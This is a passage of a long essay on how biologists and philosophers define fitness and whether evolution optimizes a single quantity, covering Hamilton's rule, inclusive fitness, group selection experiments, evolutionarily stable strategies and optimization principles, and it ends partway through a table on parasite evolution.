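The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. If the fittest are by definition the organisms that leave the most offspring, the phrase is a tautology. Ramsey and Pence, in *Fitness*, cite a version of this complaint from 1879. The philosopher Karl Popper made it for a time, and creationists still do. Some biologists invited the complaint with their definitions. In 1968, the embryologist C. H. Waddington defined the fittest as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

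The complaint does apply to realized fitness. As an objective, realized fitness has the same defect as the bottle cap's, because whatever spreads counts as the fittest. It also counts luck as fitness. If lightning kills the faster of two gazelles before it breeds, the faster one is less fit by this definition, and nobody could attribute the result to genetic drift.

The philosophers Robert Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) proposed the propensity interpretation, in which fitness is a disposition to survive and reproduce. Salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and a fair coin has an even chance of heads even if it lands tails three times in a row. In the same way, the faster gazelle was disposed to leave more young, though it left none. On this view, the statement that fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring is a claim about causes, and a less fit organism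 may still do better in a given case. This seems a good answer to the complaint, but it requires specifying which number measures the disposition.

Mills and Beatty defined fitness as the expected number of offspring. This definition has a problem with the variable type, which has the higher expected number in an average generation but still loses. Variation within a generation creates another problem. Sober imagines two cows that always have two calves each and two that each have one or three, with equal chances. Each pair has an expected total of four calves, but the steady pair's expected share of all the calves is about 52 per cent, because each calf changes the shares more when the total is small.

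The population geneticist John Gillespie showed in the 1970s that the penalty in such cases is roughly the variance divided by the size of the whole population. Sober concludes that fitness is then not a disposition of the organism, because the fitness of each strategy depends on how many cows there are, even if the cows stand in separate corners of a field and have no effect on one another.

Critics also asked over what period to measure fitness. A mother with ten daughters and a mother with five sons and five daughters have the same number of offspring, but may have different numbers of grandchildren if one sex is scarce. In the 1950s the geneticist John Thoday proposed defining fitness as the probability of leaving descendants after a hundred million years. Sober sees no need to choose one period, because long-term fitness summarizes a series of short-term fitnesses. The two can differ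 without contradiction, just as one baby may be more likely than another to reach age 20 but less likely to reach 60.

In 1990 Brandon accepted that the formula would vary, and defined fitness as the expected number of offspring minus a correction that biologists must work out for each case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, this amounts to an open-ended set of measures and does not define a single property. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey offered a single formula in 2013:

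F = exp( lim (1/t) × E[ln φ(t)] )

Here φ(t) is the number of descendants after t generations, E is the average over all possible outcomes for the lineage, and the limit is taken as t goes to infinity. The formula gives 1.73 for the variable type and 1.9 for the steady type, as it should. It gives 0 to any organism whose line is certain to die out eventually, such as one that leaves either no offspring or two, with equal chances. It therefore cannot rank such organisms, however long their lines last.

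Other philosophers gave up on the propensity interpretation. Frédéric Bouchard and Alex Rosenberg proposed that the fitter organism is the one that better solves the "design problems" its environment sets, although it is hard to list these problems without assuming that the aim is to leave descendants. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew argued in 2002 that the fitness in biologists' equations is a statistical summary and causes nothing. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) proposes using a conditional probability to avoid circularity.

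### One quantity or several

Takacs and Bourrat (2024), in *Context Matters*, argue that the main measures convert into one another and that r is the most general. Autzen and Okasha had objected that the type with the highest r need not win when the environment varies. Much of this dispute is about notation, because the two sides define r differently. Autzen and Okasha's r is the logarithm of the average, which for the variable type is ln 2, or 0.69, higher than the steady type's 0.64. Takacs and Bourrat's r is the average of the logarithms, which equals the logarithm of the geometric mean. For the variable type it is (ln 1 + ln 3)/2, or 0.55, lower than the steady type's 0.64.

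Metz and colleagues also hold that there is "one master fitness concept", the long-run growth rate of a type in a given environment, which biologists call invasion fitness when the type is a rare newcomer. In constant conditions, r is above 0 exactly when R₀ is above 1, so the two measures agree on whether a type will spread, as long as we calculate both at the actual level of crowding. In the population of A where half of every age group dies each year, a lone B has an R₀ of 0.75 and an r of −0.14, so B declines by either measure. B looked better only when we calculated R₀ for an empty world.

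Autzen and Okasha reply that no measure of fitness is correct everywhere, because the right one depends on the question and the model, and that evolutionary biology manages well without a universal measure. But they do accept a common test, that the type with the highest score should be able to resist invasion by others. This brings them fairly close to Metz and colleagues, who limit the master concept to large populations and use inclusive fitness for some other cases.

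Some proposals are harder to reconcile. In clonal plants and colonies of several species, it is unclear what counts as an offspring. Leigh Van Valen suggested measuring fitness in these cases by control of energy, and Bouchard suggested measuring it by how long a lineage is likely to persist. A lineage might persist for a very long time without becoming numerous.

For animals such as humans, whose offspring are easy to count, the evidence favours treating r, R₀ and the geometric mean as proxies for long-run growth. Unlike the concert-goers' interests, these measures do not conflict, since each gives the right answer in the conditions it assumes. But long-run growth depends on the environment, which includes the other members of the population. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) lists several standard measures that depend only on an organism's own traits and its external surroundings,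 an assumption that fails once the organism's competitors affect how many of its young survive. Whether A or B is fitter, for example, depends on how crowding kills. The claim that evolution optimizes long-run growth is therefore incomplete until the environment is specified, and selection itself keeps changing that environment.

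## Kin selection and group selection, from 1964

Relatives share alleles, so an allele can spread by making its carriers help their relatives, even when the helpers have fewer offspring as a result. Biologists call this kin selection. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out its mathematics in 1964 and defined inclusive fitness, which Hubinger and colleagues say evolution optimized humans for. Other biologists have explained the same behaviour by selection between groups, which raises the question of whether individuals and groups have separate objectives.

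Fisher had already seen the main idea of kin selection. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, quotes his discussion of caterpillars that taste bad. The taste usually doesn't save the caterpillar a bird tries, but the bird then avoids similar caterpillars nearby, which are probably the dead one's siblings. Fisher reckoned that protecting a sibling counts half as much as protecting oneself.

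### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, began with parental care. Parents spend effort on their young that they could have spent on surviving and breeding again. Genes for this behaviour can spread because each child has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of any given gene in the parent. A full brother or sister has the same chance, so selection can favour help to siblings too. Hamilton's rule gives the general condition. An allele that causes an act of help spreads if

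rb > c

where c is the number of offspring that the act costs the helper, b is the number of extra offspring it gives the recipient, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is 1/2, for half-siblings 1/4 and for cousins 1/8. If an animal gives up two offspring so that its sister can raise five more, the act satisfies the rule, because 1/2 × 5 = 2.5. If the sister raises only three more, it does not. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly joked about laying down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the two sides of the rule are equal.

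Hamilton first calculated relatedness, r, from family trees. In 1970 he used the Price equation to redefine it statistically, as how much an allele's presence in the helper raises the chance that the recipient has it too. Kinship is the usual reason for such a link, but *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) mentions others, such as the movement of genes between neighbouring microbes. If an animal's neighbours are no more likely than the rest of the population to share its alleles, r is zero and help that reduces the helper's own reproduction cannot spread.

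### Inclusive fitness and the problem of double counting

Hamilton's rule judges a single kind of act, while inclusive fitness is a total for an individual. To calculate it, Hamilton starts with the offspring that the individual raises to adulthood and removes the effects of other individuals' help and harm. Hamilton then adds the effects that the individual has on others' offspring, each multiplied by relatedness:

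inclusive fitness = offspring without any social effects + effect of own behaviour on own offspring + Σ r × (effect of own behaviour on another's offspring)

where the sum covers everyone the individual affects.

A common simplified definition of inclusive fitness, an individual's own offspring plus its relatives' offspring weighted by relatedness, counts some offspring twice. Suppose that each carrier of a rare allele gives up two offspring to help a full sibling raise three more. Half of the carriers' siblings are also carriers, so a carrier gains 1.5 offspring on average from a sibling's help. It therefore has 0.5 fewer offspring than a typical non-carrier, which neither gives nor receives help, and the allele declines, as Hamilton's rule predicts. The simplified definition adds 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 for the sibling's extra offspring to the carrier's own loss of 0.5, which gives a gain of 1. This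 is wrong because it credits the same help to both the giver and the recipient.

Two methods avoid the mistake. Neighbour-modulated fitness counts only an individual's own offspring, including whatever neighbours add or take away, which for the carrier comes to −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. Inclusive fitness credits offspring to the individual whose behaviour caused them, so the carrier loses 2 and gains 1/2 × 3, which is again −0.5. Birch and Okasha explain that the two methods generally agree about which behaviour will spread. Hamilton found the neighbour-modulated formulas unwieldy, but modellers now tend to prefer them because they can be used without deciding who controls what. Inclusive fitness includes only effects that the individual controls, so biologists can ask what an organism should do to increase it, though whether organisms act as if maximizing it is a separate question.

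Double counting also occurs in published research. A study of 60 bird species found that chicks begged less honestly when their parents were likely to separate or die before breeding again. Critics objected that separation should make no difference, because a chick then gets twice as many half-siblings as it would have had full siblings, at half the relatedness. Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness*, reply that the chick did not cause all those half-siblings to exist. Suppose a chick asks for less food, leaving each parent with a benefit B to spend on later young. If the parents stay together, full siblings receive 2B, worth 2B × 1/2 = B to the chick. If the parents separate, half-siblings receive the same 2B, worth only 2B × 1/4 = B/2. The chick then has less to gain from restraint, which fits the begging data.

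Biologists were still arguing in November 2026 about which offspring to leave out when calculating an individual's inclusive fitness. In some termites, the queen cannot reproduce without workers. If every offspring that depends on help is left out, her inclusive fitness is zero, and selection would seem never to favour becoming a queen. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions therefore proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which counts those offspring. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, object that this brings back double counting, and that correcting for it only produces the same predictions as inclusive fitness.

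Wild and West argue that biologists should remove only social effects that differ from the population average. A queen with f offspring who swapped roles with a worker would lose f and gain r × f through the worker, so she does better to remain queen. Modellers use the concept this way, although Hamilton's phrase "stripped of all components" due to the social environment makes it understandable to read him as removing all social effects. On Wild and West's reading, inclusive fitness measures how an individual's behaviour compares with the current population's, so calculating it requires information about the population as well as the individual.

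Hamilton hoped to find a quantity that selection increases. He proved that mean inclusive fitness always rises if individuals only help their neighbours, assuming one locus, random mating, and selection slow enough for the approximations to work. If individuals can also harm their neighbours, selection still moves the population in the direction of higher mean inclusive fitness, but it may overshoot and lower the mean. The result resembles MAX-B, with inclusive fitness in place of ordinary fitness. Like the older hill-climbing results, it covers only one locus.

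### Selection within and between groups

Before Hamilton's work, biologists often explained self-sacrifice by its benefit to the group or the species. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals limit their breeding so that the group does not exhaust its food. Critics replied that any animal that bred without restraint would leave more young than the rest of its group, so restraint would disappear. This holds within a group, but groups with more restrained members might grow faster than other groups.

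Price in 1972 and Hamilton in 1975 found a way to measure both effects at once, now known as multilevel selection. Let p be 1 for individuals with an allele and 0 for everyone else, so that its average, p̄, is the allele's frequency. If offspring inherit the allele unchanged, the Price equation reduces to w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w, p). In a population divided into groups of equal size, this covariance splits into two parts:

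w̄Δp̄ = Cov(W, P) + E[Cov(w, p) within each group]

Here W is a group's mean fitness, P is the allele's frequency in the group, and E is an average over groups. The term with W and P is positive if groups with more carriers grow faster. The other term is negative if carriers do worse than non-carriers in their own group.

Suppose one group of ten has 8 cooperators and another has 2. Each member leaves 2 offspring plus 5 times the fraction of its group that cooperates, except that cooperators leave 1 fewer. Offspring are the same type as their parents.

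| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators among parents | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Cooperators among offspring | 40 of 52 | 4 of 28 | 44 of 80 |
| Change in cooperators' share | 0.80 to 0.77 | 0.20 to 0.14 | 0.50 to 0.55 |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises overall, because most cooperators live in the group that grows faster. The groups' mean fitnesses, 5.2 and 2.8, are each 1.2 from the overall mean of 4, and their shares of cooperators are each 0.3 from the overall share of 0.5. The covariance between groups is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, and dividing by the overall mean fitness gives +0.09. Within each group, cooperators leave one fewer offspring than the others, which gives a covariance of −0.16, or −0.04 after the same division. The two contributions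 add up to 0.05, the actual rise in the cooperators' overall share.

The cooperators gain only while they remain concentrated. If the two groups never mix, non-cooperators eventually take over both. If the offspring of many such groups mix and form new groups of ten at random, the cooperators' share falls from 55 per cent to about 52 per cent in one generation and keeps falling if the mixing continues. Mean fitness is 6 if everyone cooperates and 2 if nobody does, so selection makes this population worse off.

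### Beetles and hens

In the 1960s and 1970s many biologists thought selection between groups was possible but probably too weak to matter. Michael Wade tested this with flour beetles in an experiment published in 1976. Each treatment had 48 populations. Wade started each population with 16 adults and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment Wade used the largest populations to found the next 48, and in another the smallest. In the control treatment every population founded its own successor, so selection could act only within populations.

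The control populations of flour beetles shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds. Selection between populations had a large effect within three or four rounds, and the selected populations at times differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. Changes in cannibalism explained part of the difference, as the beetles eat one another's eggs and young.

William Muir of Purdue University applied the same idea to egg production in a breeding programme that began in 1982. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers may be picking hens that do well at their cage-mates' expense. Muir caged each cockerel's daughters together and selected or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent within a few generations, close to the rate among unselected hens kept alone. Annual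 production rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen present at the start of the year, mainly because the hens lived longer.

These experiments are good evidence that selection between groups can be fast and strong. They show little about how often it is strong in nature, because the experimenters decided which groups would breed. They also cannot distinguish group selection from kin selection. Muir's hens were caged with their sisters and half-sisters, so a hen that pecked less was sparing her relatives. Wade's beetles were also related, because the founders of each new population came from a single old one.

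### The dispute of 2010 to 2025

In a eusocial species, such as the honeybee, some individuals give up part or all of their own reproduction to raise the offspring of others. Kin selection had been the main explanation for this behaviour for four decades when Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) argued in *The evolution of eusociality* that ordinary models of natural selection explain it better. They wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". E. O. Wilson, an ant specialist, had once been an enthusiastic supporter of kin selection. Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011) replied in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, which had 137 signatories, that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection.

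Birch and Okasha show that both sides were right about the rule they had in mind. Suppose again that helping costs 2 offspring and gives a full sibling 3, but that two siblings who help each other each gain a bonus of 0.8. If b is 3 and c is 2, Hamilton's rule implies that help never spreads, since 1/2 × 3 is less than 2. But in a simple model in which individuals carry one copy of each gene, help spreads once helpers exceed 25 per cent of the population. As helpers become more common, a helper's sibling is more likely to be a helper too, so more pairs receive the bonus. Nowak and colleagues had in mind a rule like this, with fixed values for b and c, which is exact only if costs and benefits simply add up.

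The defenders meant a version that David Queller introduced in *A general model for kin selection* (1992). It calculates b and c by linear regression, which finds the straight-line formula that best fits a set of data. The formula estimates each individual's number of offspring, w, from its own genes, p, and its partner's genes, p′:

w = α − cp + bp′ + error

where α is a constant. Substituting this into the Price equation gives w̄Δp̄ = (rb − c) × Var(p), with r equal to Cov(p′, p) / Var(p). The allele therefore spreads exactly when rb is greater than c, whether or not there is a bonus. In the example of the siblings, when 10 per cent of the population are helpers, c comes out at 1.71 and rb at 1.65, so help declines. At 50 per cent, c is 1.60 and rb is 1.70, so help spreads. The rule is correct both times, but the cost of helping appears to have changed even though the act itself is the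 same.

*Limitations of inclusive fitness* (Allen, Nowak and Wilson, 2013) argues that this version neither predicts nor explains anything. To calculate b and c, a biologist needs to know how many offspring everyone left, and by then it is already clear whether the allele spread. Regression also finds correlations, which need not be causes. The paper gives the example of a "hanger-on" that seeks out successful individuals but has no effect on them. Individuals partnered with a hanger-on have more offspring than average, so b is positive and the hanger-on looks helpful. Another example is a jealous animal that attacks successful rivals, reducing its own offspring from 1 to 0 and its victim's from 5 to 4. The victim still has more offspring than most, so the regression classifies the attack as costly cooperation.

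Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, accepts much of this. By analogy, a candidate wins a US presidential election by getting more than 269 electoral college votes, but the final state-by-state count does not predict the result. Birch defends the general rule as a way to sort explanations. If selection spreads a trait that reduces its bearer's lifetime reproduction, the rule implies that related individuals must benefit, and biologists can then look for the cause of the relatedness. In the case of the hanger-on, rb equals c, so the rule correctly implies that selection is not spreading the trait. This defence is reasonable, but Birch's claim is far more modest than the one the 137 signatories made.

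The bonus is a more serious problem for the idea of an individual's inclusive fitness. Hamilton's method credits each offspring to whoever caused it, but neither sibling alone caused the bonus. Birch argues that this matters little if mutations have small effects. If a mutation raises the chance of helping by one percentage point, the chance that it makes both siblings help is about one in ten thousand, which is small enough to ignore. Hamilton and Fisher both thought that complex adaptations evolve through many mutations of this size. But the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that small populations often lose small useful mutations by chance, and H. Allen Orr later showed that the early steps towards an optimum tend to be larger than Fisher thought. Inclusive fitness is therefore more reliable for explaining how selection fine-tunes an adaptation than how the adaptation originated.

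van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, keeps the regression but drops the requirement of a straight line. For the siblings, this adds a term for the bonus:

r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ > c

Here r₀₁ and b₀₁ are the ordinary relatedness and benefit, 1/2 and 3. The bonus, b₁₁, is 0.8, and r₁₁ measures how much more likely a helper is than a non-helper to be in a pair where both help. When 10 per cent of the population are helpers, r₁₁ is 0.55 and the left side is 1.94, just below the cost of 2. At 50 per cent, r₁₁ is 0.75 and the left side is 2.1. The cost and both benefits now stay the same, and only r₁₁ changes.

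Van Veelen uses this to answer defenders who appeal to the rule's generality. An even simpler rule, that an allele spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than average, is also always correct, but biologists don't use it to explain altruism because it leaves out the help that relatives give. By the same reasoning, a rule with a single benefit leaves out the bonus, so it can always be correct and still be a poor explanation. Van Veelen also argues that a dozen studies that set out to test Hamilton's rule were not meaningful tests, because the regression version cannot fail. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) had shown that the rule can fail if costs and benefits are defined as what would change if an individual behaved differently.

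One reviewer thought the 2025 paper might help end the dispute over inclusive fitness, since van Veelen had been one of the theory's harshest critics. But the reviewer doubted that field biologists could estimate so many quantities. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes the new rule but notes that it does not predict the outcome of selection either.

The two sides differ less about the biology, and both accept that kin selection occurs. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, conclude that the 2010 model neither refutes kin selection nor offers new insight into eusociality. They say the model's defenders now claim only that other factors determine which species become eusocial when relatedness is uniformly high. They reply that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule, since b and c can vary while r stays the same. Nowak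 and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, maintain that their critics have distorted the 2010 paper.

### One change, divided in two ways

According to Birch and Okasha, most biologists who study social evolution regard kin selection and group selection as equivalent descriptions. The two groups of ten can be used to check this. A cooperator gives up 1 offspring but raises its group's share of cooperators by a tenth, which gives each of the ten members, including itself, 0.5 extra offspring. Its net loss, c, is therefore 0.5, and its nine companions gain a total, b, of 4.5. On average, 64 per cent of a cooperator's companions are cooperators, against 36 per cent of a non-cooperator's. The difference, 0.289 before rounding, is r. Since rb is 1.3, which is greater than c, cooperation should spread. The predicted change is (1.3 − 0.5) × 0.25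 / 4 = 0.05, which matches the group calculation.

The two calculations give the same total but divide it differently. The kin calculation gives about +0.08 for effects on companions and −0.03 for the net cost to cooperators, while the group calculation gives +0.09 between groups and −0.04 within them. The difference matters if we read the parts as causes. Suppose that carriers of an allele leave 3 offspring each, everyone else leaves 2, and nobody affects anybody else. If eight members of one group and two of the other are carriers, the group calculation attributes 36 per cent of the allele's rise to selection between groups, although group membership makes no difference to anyone. The kin calculation correctly attributes the whole rise to the allele's effect on its carriers. But it has false positives too, such as the hanger-on.

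Kin selection and group selection are equivalent only where a population is divided into separate groups, because the group calculation needs them. Many animals live in overlapping neighbourhoods instead. The equivalence also holds only for the regression version of Hamilton's rule. Van Veelen and others have argued that kin selection and group selection are not equivalent, and they are right about the version with fixed costs and benefits.

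Even so, kin selection and group selection do not give evolution two objectives. One biologist might say that Muir selected hens for the output of their cage, and another that he selected them for inclusive fitness, but both could calculate the same change in gene frequencies. Selection within groups and selection between groups can act in opposite directions, but both change the frequency of the same allele, so their effects add up to a single net change.

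The firm faces fixed prices, but the weight that selection gives to effects on others, their relatedness r, depends on who interacts with whom. In the two groups of ten, r was 0.29 and selection favoured cooperation. After random mixing, r was zero and selection opposed the same act, although its effects on the reproduction of actor and recipients were unchanged. We therefore can't infer which behaviour evolution favoured from the claim that it optimized humans for inclusive fitness, unless we also know who lived with whom. Relatedness is also a property of alleles first and of individuals second. The genes that an individual inherits from its mother can have a different relatedness to a half-sibling from the genes it inherits from its father, and the individual then has more than one inclusive fitness.

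## Frequency dependence and the condition for an optimum, from 1973

Whether selection favours helping depends on who an animal's neighbours are, but for many other traits it depends on what the neighbours do. This is frequency dependence, in which a type's fitness changes with how common it and its rivals are. Wright himself recognized that the image of a population climbing a fixed landscape does not fit such cases. From the 1970s biologists studied them with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. This work eventually produced an exact condition under which evolution has a single objective, at least in a broad class of models.

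### Limited war

Male snakes of many species fight by wrestling and do not use their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together, but hold back when a rival turns and exposes its flank. Biologists used to explain this restraint, like self-sacrifice, as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to account for it, and asked whether restraint could benefit the individual. (This is the same Price who had rescued Fisher's theorem a year earlier.)

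John Maynard Smith and George Price used a computer to simulate 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies. An animal gained 60 points for a win, lost 100 for a serious injury, and gained up to 20 for the time saved by a short contest. "Hawks" attacked until they won or were badly hurt, while "mice" made only harmless displays and fled from any attack. In a population of hawks, a hawk averaged −19.5 points and a mouse +19.5, so mice would spread. In a population of mice, a hawk averaged 80 and a mouse 29, so hawks would spread. "Retaliators" displayed until an opponent attacked and then fought back. In a population of retaliators, no other strategy did better than retaliating, though mice did equally well because neither mice nor retaliators attack first.

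Maynard Smith and Price introduced the term evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, for a strategy that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone has adopted it. Let E(J, I) be the average payoff to strategy J against an opponent that plays I. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J,

E(I, I) > E(J, I), or E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

The part of the condition after "or" covers a rival that does equally well while rare and might become common through drift. Retaliators narrowly fail this part because a retaliator and a mouse both average 29 against a mouse, so nothing stops mice from becoming more common through drift. Once mice exceed about 7 per cent, a strategy that occasionally attacks to test its opponent replaces plain retaliation. The result also depends on how dangerous the weapons are. In the simulation, an attack caused serious injury 10 per cent of the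 time, and at 90 per cent hawks would have been stable.

Textbooks usually teach a simpler game that Maynard Smith developed later, Hawk–Dove. Two animals contest a resource worth V extra offspring. Two doves settle the matter peacefully, with an even chance each. A dove gives way to a hawk. Two hawks fight, and the loser pays a cost C. With V = 2 and C = 4, each of two fighting hawks has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, an average of −1. The average payoffs are:

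| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's payoff | −1 | 2 |
| Dove's payoff | 0 | 1 |

In a population of doves everyone averages 1. A lone hawk gets 2 from every contest, so hawks spread until they make up half the population, when both types average 0.5. Above that share hawks do worse than doves, and below it they do better, so the population stays there. Selection has halved the mean payoff, which is 1 − 2h², where h is the hawks' share, and so falls as hawks spread. The example violates both MAX-A and MAX-B without recombination, mutation or environmental change. A mixed outcome is not unusual, since Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) concluded in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that evenly matched opponents will probably end up with one.

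The waste can be total. Suppose opponents cannot injure each other, so that the one willing to continue longer wins a prize worth v, and both pay for the time they spend. Maynard Smith and Price showed that the stable strategy is to be unpredictable, choosing a limit x on the cost with probability density

p(x) = (1/v) e^(−x/v)

In a population that plays this strategy, an animal that always gave up at once would earn exactly 0. Every other limit earns the same, so the average payoff is also 0. On average, the contestants together lose as much by competing as the prize is worth. If they had tossed a coin for it, each would have gained v/2 on average.

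### From shrubs to trees

Plants compete for light in a similar way. Iwasa, Cohen and Leon point out in *Tree height and crown shape, as results of competitive games* that higher leaves shade lower ones but not the reverse. A trunk therefore benefits a plant if it lifts the plant above its neighbours, although plants of equal height would all receive the same light without trunks.

Suppose a plant collects enough light for 20 seeds if it is level with its neighbours, 25 if it is taller and 12 if it is shorter. Growing a trunk of 1, 2 or 3 metres reduces that number by 2, 6 or 12. In a population of shrubs without trunks, each plant leaves 20 seeds. A mutant with a 1-metre trunk leaves 23, so its descendants take over, after which each plant leaves only 18. A mutant with a 2-metre trunk then leaves 19, so its descendants take over too, and each plant leaves 14. No other height can then spread,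 because a 3-metre plant would leave 13 seeds and a shorter one at most 12. At each step the successful plants left more seeds than their neighbours, but each plant now leaves 30 per cent fewer than the original shrubs did.

*Competitive games among plants*, from the University of Texas at Austin, describes the same pattern in a fuller model, where taller plants invade one after another as fitness falls. In *Plant height and evolutionary games*, Falster and Westoby (2003) attribute the vertical structure of the world's vegetation, which is inefficient for growth, to arms races like this one.

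### Invasion fitness and branching

Payoff tables suit a few fixed strategies. For traits that vary continuously, such as height, biologists use invasion fitness, which for a rare type Y among residents of type X is

s_X(Y) = ρ(Y, E_X)

Here ρ is the long-run growth rate and E_X is the environment that the residents create, themselves included. Y can spread if s_X(Y) is positive and dies out if it is negative. The resident's invasion fitness, s_X(X), is always zero, because an established population neither disappears nor grows without limit. A successful newcomer's invasion fitness therefore starts above zero and falls to zero once it has taken over.

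If mutations have small effects, a population moves step by step in whichever direction invasion fitness rises. This sounds like gradient ascent, but each step changes the surface, and the results can be very strange. Suppose birds vary in beak size, with 0 marking the size best suited to the most common seeds. Let the residents have size x, and let the invasion fitness of a bird with size y be

s_x(y) = (y − x)(y − 3x)

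If the residents are at 1, a mutant at 0.9 has an invasion fitness of 0.21 and a mutant at 1.1 has −0.19. Selection therefore moves beak size towards 0 from either side. When the residents reach 0, the formula becomes y², which is positive for every size except 0. Selection has led the population to a beak size that is now the worst available, because every bird eats the same seeds and they have become scarce.

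Selection here leads the population to a fitness minimum, which would not happen if fitness did not depend on the population's current traits. The minimum forms as the population arrives. Birds at 0.1 and −0.1 can each invade a population of the other, so both types persist, and they move further apart as later mutations arise. This process is called evolutionary branching, and Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004) describe it in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* as a way for selection itself to create diversity. In sexual species, interbreeding would tend to blend the two types again unless birds preferred mates like themselves.

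### The condition for a single objective

In Hawk–Dove, a quantity can rise as hawks spread and still fail to show which type will win. One example is the product h(1 − h), where h is the frequency of hawk play. It rises steadily to its maximum of 0.25 as hawks increase from almost none to half the population. If the only available types are birds that play hawk in 30 per cent of contests and birds that do so in 80 per cent, the product is 0.21 for the first type and 0.16 for the second. If selection maximized this product, the 30 per cent type would win, but each type can invade a population of the other, and both persist.

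Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, therefore set a stricter test. They define an optimization principle as a function of traits alone whose maximum gives the outcome of evolution under any constraint on the available traits. Without the words "under any constraint", the definition would be as trivial as the bottle cap's objective, because anyone can work out where evolution will stop and then construct a function that peaks there, as Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*.

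Metz and colleagues had circulated their answer in 1996, but it spent more than ten years in a drawer after journals rejected it. An optimization principle exists if and only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)]

Here ψ(X) is a single number for the type's ability to cope, and φ(E) is a single number for the quality of the environment. The formula uses only the sign of the growth rate, because what matters is whether a type increases or declines.

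The condition is sufficient for an optimum. Residents have a growth rate of zero, so the environment they create must have a quality of −ψ(resident). For a newcomer, the sum is then ψ(newcomer) − ψ(resident), which is positive only if the newcomer has the higher score. The available type with the highest score therefore wins.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose some function ψ predicts the outcome under any constraint. Then it also predicts the outcome when only two types are available, so one type can invade another exactly when its ψ is higher. The formula follows if we assign the quality −ψ(resident) to each resident's environment.

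Metz and colleagues describe such an environment as acting on fitness in an effectively one-dimensional, monotone way. One-dimensional means that a single number captures everything about the environment that determines whether a type grows or declines. Monotone means that increasing this number never changes any type's growth into decline.

One of their examples concerns birds that need nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, each breeding bird raises three young, and half of all adults and young survive the winter. The survivors draw lots for the sites, and the losers leave. The population settles at 200 birds competing for 100 sites. Each bird has a one-half chance of getting a site, and a bird that gets one contributes two survivors the following spring, counting itself and its young, so on average each bird replaces itself. A mutant that raises five young contributes three survivors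 if it gets a site, or 1.5 on average, so it spreads. When it has taken over, 300 birds compete for the same 100 sites, and each bird again replaces only itself on average. The number of young per nest is an optimization principle in this example, and the number of sites per bird measures the quality of the environment.

While the number of young went up, the sites per bird went down, from a half to a third. Every optimization principle comes with a decline like this, described by what Metz and colleagues call a pessimization or *Verelendung* principle, after the German for "immiseration". A type wins by surviving in conditions too poor for its rivals, and its own success creates those conditions. Gyllenberg and colleagues write that "in the end the worst attainable world remains". Optimizing a single objective is therefore quite different from raising mean fitness. In an example from Dieckmann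 and Ferrière, evolution maximizes a population's growth rate when uncrowded, and the population then swings so violently between abundance and scarcity that it risks extinction.

### When the objective is r or R₀

An optimization principle need not be a familiar measure of fitness. For evolution simply to maximize the growth rate r or lifetime reproduction R₀, conditions must be constant and one of these equations must hold:

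r(X, E) = g(r(X, E₀), E)

ln R₀(X, E) = g(ln R₀(X, E₀), E)

where E₀ is any fixed environment and g is a function that increases with its first argument. In plain terms, the measure must rank the types in the same order in every environment they might create. A biologist could then rank them in an empty tank and trust the result in a crowded pond. As with types A and B, r passes this test if crowding adds the same death rate to every individual, and R₀ passes it if crowding affects only an early stage of life and the evolving trait affects only later ones.

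Small changes in the ecology can change which quantity evolution maximizes. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model in which animals that mature later reproduce faster. If crowding raises the death rate of young and adults equally, evolution maximizes r. If it raises only the death rate of the young, evolution maximizes the logarithm of R₀ (measured in an empty environment) divided by the age at maturity, which is neither r nor R₀.

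For a long time, epidemiologists generally assumed that a parasite evolves to maximize its R₀, the number of new infections that one infected host causes in a population otherwise free of the disease. Gyllenberg and colleagues tested this assumption on four models that differ only in how crowding affects the hosts. In the table, β is the infection rate, α is the extra death rate from the disease, d is the hosts' ordinary death rate and κ is the strength of crowding.

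| Effect of crowding | What evolution maximizes in the parasite |
|---|---|
| Lowers the hosts' birth rate | β / (α + d), equivalent to R₀ |
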